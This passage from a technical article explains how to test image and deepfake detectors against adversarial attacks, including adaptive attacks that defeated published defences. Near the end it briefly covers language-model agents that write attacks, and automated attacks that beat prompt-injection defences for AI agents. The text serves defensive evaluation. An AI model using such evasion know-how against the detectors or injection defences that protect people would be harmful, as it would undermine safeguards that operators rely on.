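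margin after the attack ≤ L · d − clean margin

For the linear detector, L is 1 and the typical synthetic image has a margin of 2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2.5 can therefore give the wrong answer a margin of at most 0.5.

The defender doesn't know an incoming image's clean margin or, for most networks, a useful value of L. The simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two attack detectors therefore attacks the image, with up to ten gradient steps inside the same budget, and estimates L from the fall in the margin. With this estimate, most of the terms in their test cancel, and the detector simply rejects the image if the defender's own attack changes its label.

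The rule works because a successfully attacked image is always within the perturbation budget of its clean original, which has a different label. A thorough enough search will find the original or another image with a different label. But the rule also rejects every clean image whose label the search can change, which on an ordinary network includes most images at larger budgets. Adversarial training reduces these false alarms by making labels harder to change.

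The table gives the simpler attack detector's results on a CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training. The adversarial training used L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and the noise training used a σ of 0.25.

| L2 budget | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, noise training | False alarms, adversarial training | Attacks caught, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 92.0% |
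| 0.1 | 29.5% | 11.2% | 7.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 43.9% | 29.8% | 98.4% |

Noise training achieved much of the reduction with a fraction of the computation. The attack detector missed a few attacks on the adversarially trained network, probably because ten steps were sometimes too few to change the label back. The more elaborate attack detector, which also looks for a nearby point with the largest margin, missed fewer but raised slightly more false alarms at most budgets.

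Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that looks for the wrong label with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, it never evaded either attack detector. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of images evaded the simpler detector and at most 0.9% evaded the other. The formal guarantee covered far fewer adaptive attacks than standard ones. At a budget of 0.1 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it covered 76% of standard attacks on the simpler detector but only 9% of adaptive ones. Estimating L from several searches instead of one raised the 9% to 98%, but it took more computing time and caused more false alarms. The adaptive attack did not try to mislead the defender's own search, for example by finding a point from which ten steps make no progress. An attack that did so would be a harder test.

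The guarantee can cover every attack if the developer uses a network with a known limit on L. On one such network, SortNet, it led to false alarms on 58.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.5. (The paper's discussion gives 35% to 41%, but its results table has those figures for the versions that estimate L.)

The approach is least practical for the L∞ attacks that most papers study. The more complex attack detector caught every attack with a budget of only 2/255 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it also rejected 90.5% of clean images.

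## Testing a defended detector

When an attack fails, either the defence works or the attack was poor, so a careless test can make a detector look safer than it is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a guide to such tests because other researchers had quickly found flaws in the evaluations of most proposed defences. Adapted to a detector with thresholds, the test has six steps:

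1. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and perturbation budget.
2. Choose the detection and rejection thresholds on clean images, then freeze them.
3. Run standard attacks, with and without access to the model.
4. Design an attack on the whole system, including its thresholds, noise and preprocessing.
5. For each input, keep the most damaging result from any attack.
6. Report clean errors, false alarms, rejections and robust error together.

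The thresholds have to stay fixed because a developer who adjusts them after seeing the attacks fits the system to those attacks. The system may then do much worse against different attacks.

### Stating what the attacker can do

A test should specify the attacker's goal, such as getting a synthetic portrait accepted as real or hiding a person from a camera. It should also define the attacker's budget precisely enough for someone else to disprove a claim of robustness. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, a larger perturbation that fools the detector does not refute the claim, though it may convince an operator that the defence is of little use.

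Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer can still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise newly drawn for each image meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing the actual outputs with the expected outputs.

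They see almost no value in testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten attack detectors, but only to show that some methods failed even then, and they later regretted not making this clear.

### Running the standard attacks

Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with projected gradient descent for L∞ budgets and Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually stop improving in fewer than 1,000 steps. The tester can check this by doubling the steps and seeing whether more attacks succeed. Running each attack from at least ten random starting points also helps.

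Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, so the 500 that Mavali and colleagues allowed against detectors of AI-generated images were a light test. For transfer attacks, a good surrogate is the same network without the defence, and the perturbation should make that surrogate highly confident in the wrong answer.

Testing with several nearly identical attacks reveals little more than testing with one. The tester should also include attacks that the developer did not use in training, because adversarial training can fit a model to one particular attack.

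Random noise is a useful extra check, but it cannot replace computed attacks. If a detector fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The number of images also matters, because an attack that fails on all 100 images tested could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

### Attacking the whole system

A deployed detector may resize an image, compress it, add noise, run a network, check the result for tampering and then apply two thresholds. An attack computed on the network alone can fail because another component disturbs it, even if a slightly different perturbation would get through all of them. The tester should therefore compute the attack through the complete system and, if there is a rejection threshold, maximise the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

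Some components, such as compression, have no useful gradient. If the component changes the image only slightly, the tester can run it normally but compute the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation. It gives poor results if the component changes the image a lot.

### Signs of a faulty test

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attacks work properly:

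| Result | Why it points to a faulty test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could have taken the same step and then improved on it |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate | The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one that the system accepts |
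| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can use every black-box method too |
| Random noise finds errors that a computed attack misses | The computed search overlooked errors within its budget |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | The tester probably adapted it badly |

The noise-trained network of Stalder and colleagues shows the problem in the first row. A one-step attack worked better against it than a supposedly stronger attack that ignored the noise.

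The rule about larger budgets applies less strictly to transfer attacks, because a larger perturbation computed on the surrogate may work less well on the target. That may have happened when the commercial detector HIVE was tested, since it caught slightly more synthetic images with a budget of 8/255 than with 4/255.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to a budget large enough for every attack to succeed. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack may succeed more often overall but fail on some images where a black-box attack succeeds. Such failures would be a reason to improve the white-box attack. They warn against using their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check.

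### Gradient masking

When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the cause is usually gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless but leaves the damaging perturbations in place. Suppose a developer rounds the linear detector's logit to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight still lowers the logit from 2 to 0. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it and use the gradient of the unrounded logit.

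Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a defence that masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the logits jump and the gradient at one point can't be relied on at the next.

The defence's developers reported that, under attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with the defence had 13.1% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training.

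Gradient masking can also happen by accident. TRADES was the variant of adversarial training that did best on CIFAR-10 in Stutz and colleagues' comparison. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing tool by an independent researcher, reports Li and colleagues' finding that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other training settings. A developer who uses TRADES should therefore run black-box attacks as well.

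### Averaging over a random defence

If a system adds noise or makes other random choices, its gradient changes from run to run, so a perturbation optimized for one run may fail on the next.

A random component might give the linear detector's gradient the wrong sign at 40% of the pixels, a different set in each run. A gradient-sign step with a budget of 8/255 then lowers the logit by only 0.63 if the attacker uses the gradient from one run. If the attacker averages the gradient over 101 runs, the sign is right at about 98% of the pixels and the same step lowers the logit by 3.0, nearly the 3.14 possible without the randomness.

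Tramèr and colleagues found this weakness in ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack that did not average over the deletions left an ordinary network with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 50%. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. With adversarial training alone, the same kind of network keeps more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust.

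Restarting a failed attack many times is a poor substitute for averaging gradients over random draws, because each attempt still follows unreliable gradients. To check whether the randomness is the obstacle, the tester can fix one random draw and attack the resulting detector. If the attack still fails, it probably has an error. Once it works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually.

Randomness can also let an attacker succeed without perturbing the input. Another defence in the same study misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who submitted the same image 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

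Diffusion models that clean an image before classification are random too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the measured robustness of such defences collapsed when the attack used correct gradients and enough random draws, even if the system took a majority vote. This result does not affect the guarantees of randomized smoothing, but it gives reason to retest patch defences such as DISPATCH, which also relies on a diffusion model.

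### Thirteen defences that failed

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to cover a variety of methods. Their attacks reduced the robustness of all thirteen to far below what had been claimed. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

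One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, used noise to detect tampering. The system measures how far the predicted label's logit leads each of the others, then repeats the measurement on noisy copies of the image. If a lead shrinks too much on average, the system flags the image. The following invented numbers show why standard attacks fail against it, with a limit of 2 on the drop in the lead:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
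|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Noise easily reverses the answer when an attack stops just past the boundary. Projected gradient descent produces a stable answer, but its lead is so abnormally large that noise removes a suspicious amount of it. The defence's developers had tried averaging this attack over the noise, which made the answer more stable, but the attack still optimised for an enormous lead.

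Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal instead. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ with the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

Here z is the full list of logits. The attacked image then has an ordinary lead as well as a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the developers had claimed the system detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected 17% of images attacked with the new objective when it used one kind of noise, and 10% when it used ten. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the system flagged some clean images but none of the attacked ones.

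This attack would probably work less well on an adversarially trained network, whose logits are harder to imitate. But it belongs in any test of an attack detector that, like Falcon, compares an image with a noisy copy.

A second example is a system that combined a classifier with a separate attack detector for each label. It accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted label gave a score above a threshold. Its developers tested it with an attack that raised the highest detector score among the wrong labels. If the classifier had predicted "cat", the attack might use its allowed perturbation to raise the score for "dog", and the system would still reject the image.

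Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label, made the classifier predict it and then raised that label's score. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In general, whenever the quantity being maximised rises, the attack should come closer to success.

### Attack software with errors

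Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of a programming error. One of the thirteen papers reported that projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and more than 32% with another. The gap is normally a few percentage points, so Tramèr and colleagues checked the code. The developers had left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. With the weaker loss, the gradient is often tiny when a network is confident, so the attack had hardly changed the input.

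Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, measured how common such differences are. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving each attack the same limit on computation. For every network, they combined the best results from all the attacks into a curve of accuracy against budget, then scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. A score of 100% means no other attack did better at any budget.

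AutoPGD, a widely used version of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one public library's code and 26% with another's. A tester who picked the weaker library would have greatly overestimated a model's robustness. Small choices, such as the number of restarts and the loss function, often caused such differences. Some other implementations crashed or mishandled labels.

To guard against this, a tester can first run the software on an undefended network, where it should succeed on almost every image. The software should also save the most damaging perturbation it finds, which is not always the last one.

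### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that a person has to design one for each defence. Their evidence included other researchers' tests of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on four of the thirteen defences. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of those four, but the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely against both. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many systems that reject inputs.

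Later work has weakened this claim. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for the strongest combination of known attack techniques. The tool partly rediscovered or improved on some hand-designed attacks, but it could use only the techniques its developers had supplied.

AI agents can also read a paper and write new code to attack the defence it describes. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), agents based on language models receive the description and code of published image defences and must produce images that defeat each one. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 easier-to-analyse ones from a self-study course.

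| Agent | Course exercises defeated | Research code defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises were a poor guide to performance on research code, where Opus 4 did more than twice as well as Sonnet 3.5. The March 2025 version of the paper cautions that a successful attack does not prove the defence itself is useless, because the researchers may have used a simplified or badly tuned version. It adds that the models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped it.

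Language models have improved a lot since then, so the 37% is probably out of date. Two more recent studies report stronger results, but on defences for language models rather than images. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside data take control of an AI agent. On one agent, five of the defences almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but an automated adaptive attack regained some success against four of them.

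Automated attacks are worth running early because one success exposes a weakness. If they all fail, the tester still has to design an attack by hand.

### A good average and a failed test

In this invented example, a platform tests a deepfake detector on 1,000 synthetic images. Reviewers catch every synthetic image they receive, so an image gets through only if the system accepts it as real.

| Test | Reported as synthetic | Sent to review | Accepted as real |
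|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 940 | 40 | 20 |
| Random noise | 930 | 50 | 20 |
| One-step attack | 830 | 120 | 50 |
| Attack that stops past the boundary | 10 | 970 | 20 |
| Transfer attack | 860 | 80 | 60 |
| Adaptive attack on the whole system | 250 | 150 | 600 |

The system stops an average of 87% of the synthetic images across the six tests, or 97% without the adaptive attack. These averages understate the risk because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. The adaptive attack gets 600 images through, and the other tests get another 40 through, so 640 images get through in at least one test.

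If 10 images went to review in every test, the other 990 passed the rejection threshold at least once, whether labeled correctly or not, so the robust error is 640/990, or 65%. Keeping the worst result for each image also matters when every attack is reasonably strong, as Stutz and colleagues found on SVHN.

The platform also tests 1,000 clean real photographs. The system accepts 945, sends 40 to review and wrongly reports 15. The platform receives 100,000 images a day and has enough staff to review at most 1,500 of them, or 1.5%. The operator set the other limits before the test.

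| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean synthetic images accepted as real | 3% | 2% |
| Real photographs wrongly reported | 2% | 1.5% |
| Clean images sent to review | 1.5% | 4% |
| Robust error | 20% | 65% |

The detector fails on the last two measures. Lowering the rejection threshold would shorten the review queue but let more attacked images through, and raising it would do the opposite. The operator therefore cannot meet both limits by changing the threshold alone. They have to either improve the model or hire more reviewers and set a much higher threshold.

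Averages over different kinds of perturbation can be misleading in the same way. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models tested against several kinds of attack.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, a maximum robust error or a list of attacks to run. Cinà and colleagues cite the Act as one reason robustness tests need to be reliable.

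These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already fall under EU safety law. Whether a detector counts as high-risk depends on its use. Remote biometric identification generally does, but a platform's filter for synthetic images may not.

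NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, so a tester can use its terms to write down the assumptions in the first step of the test. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not set a passing score.
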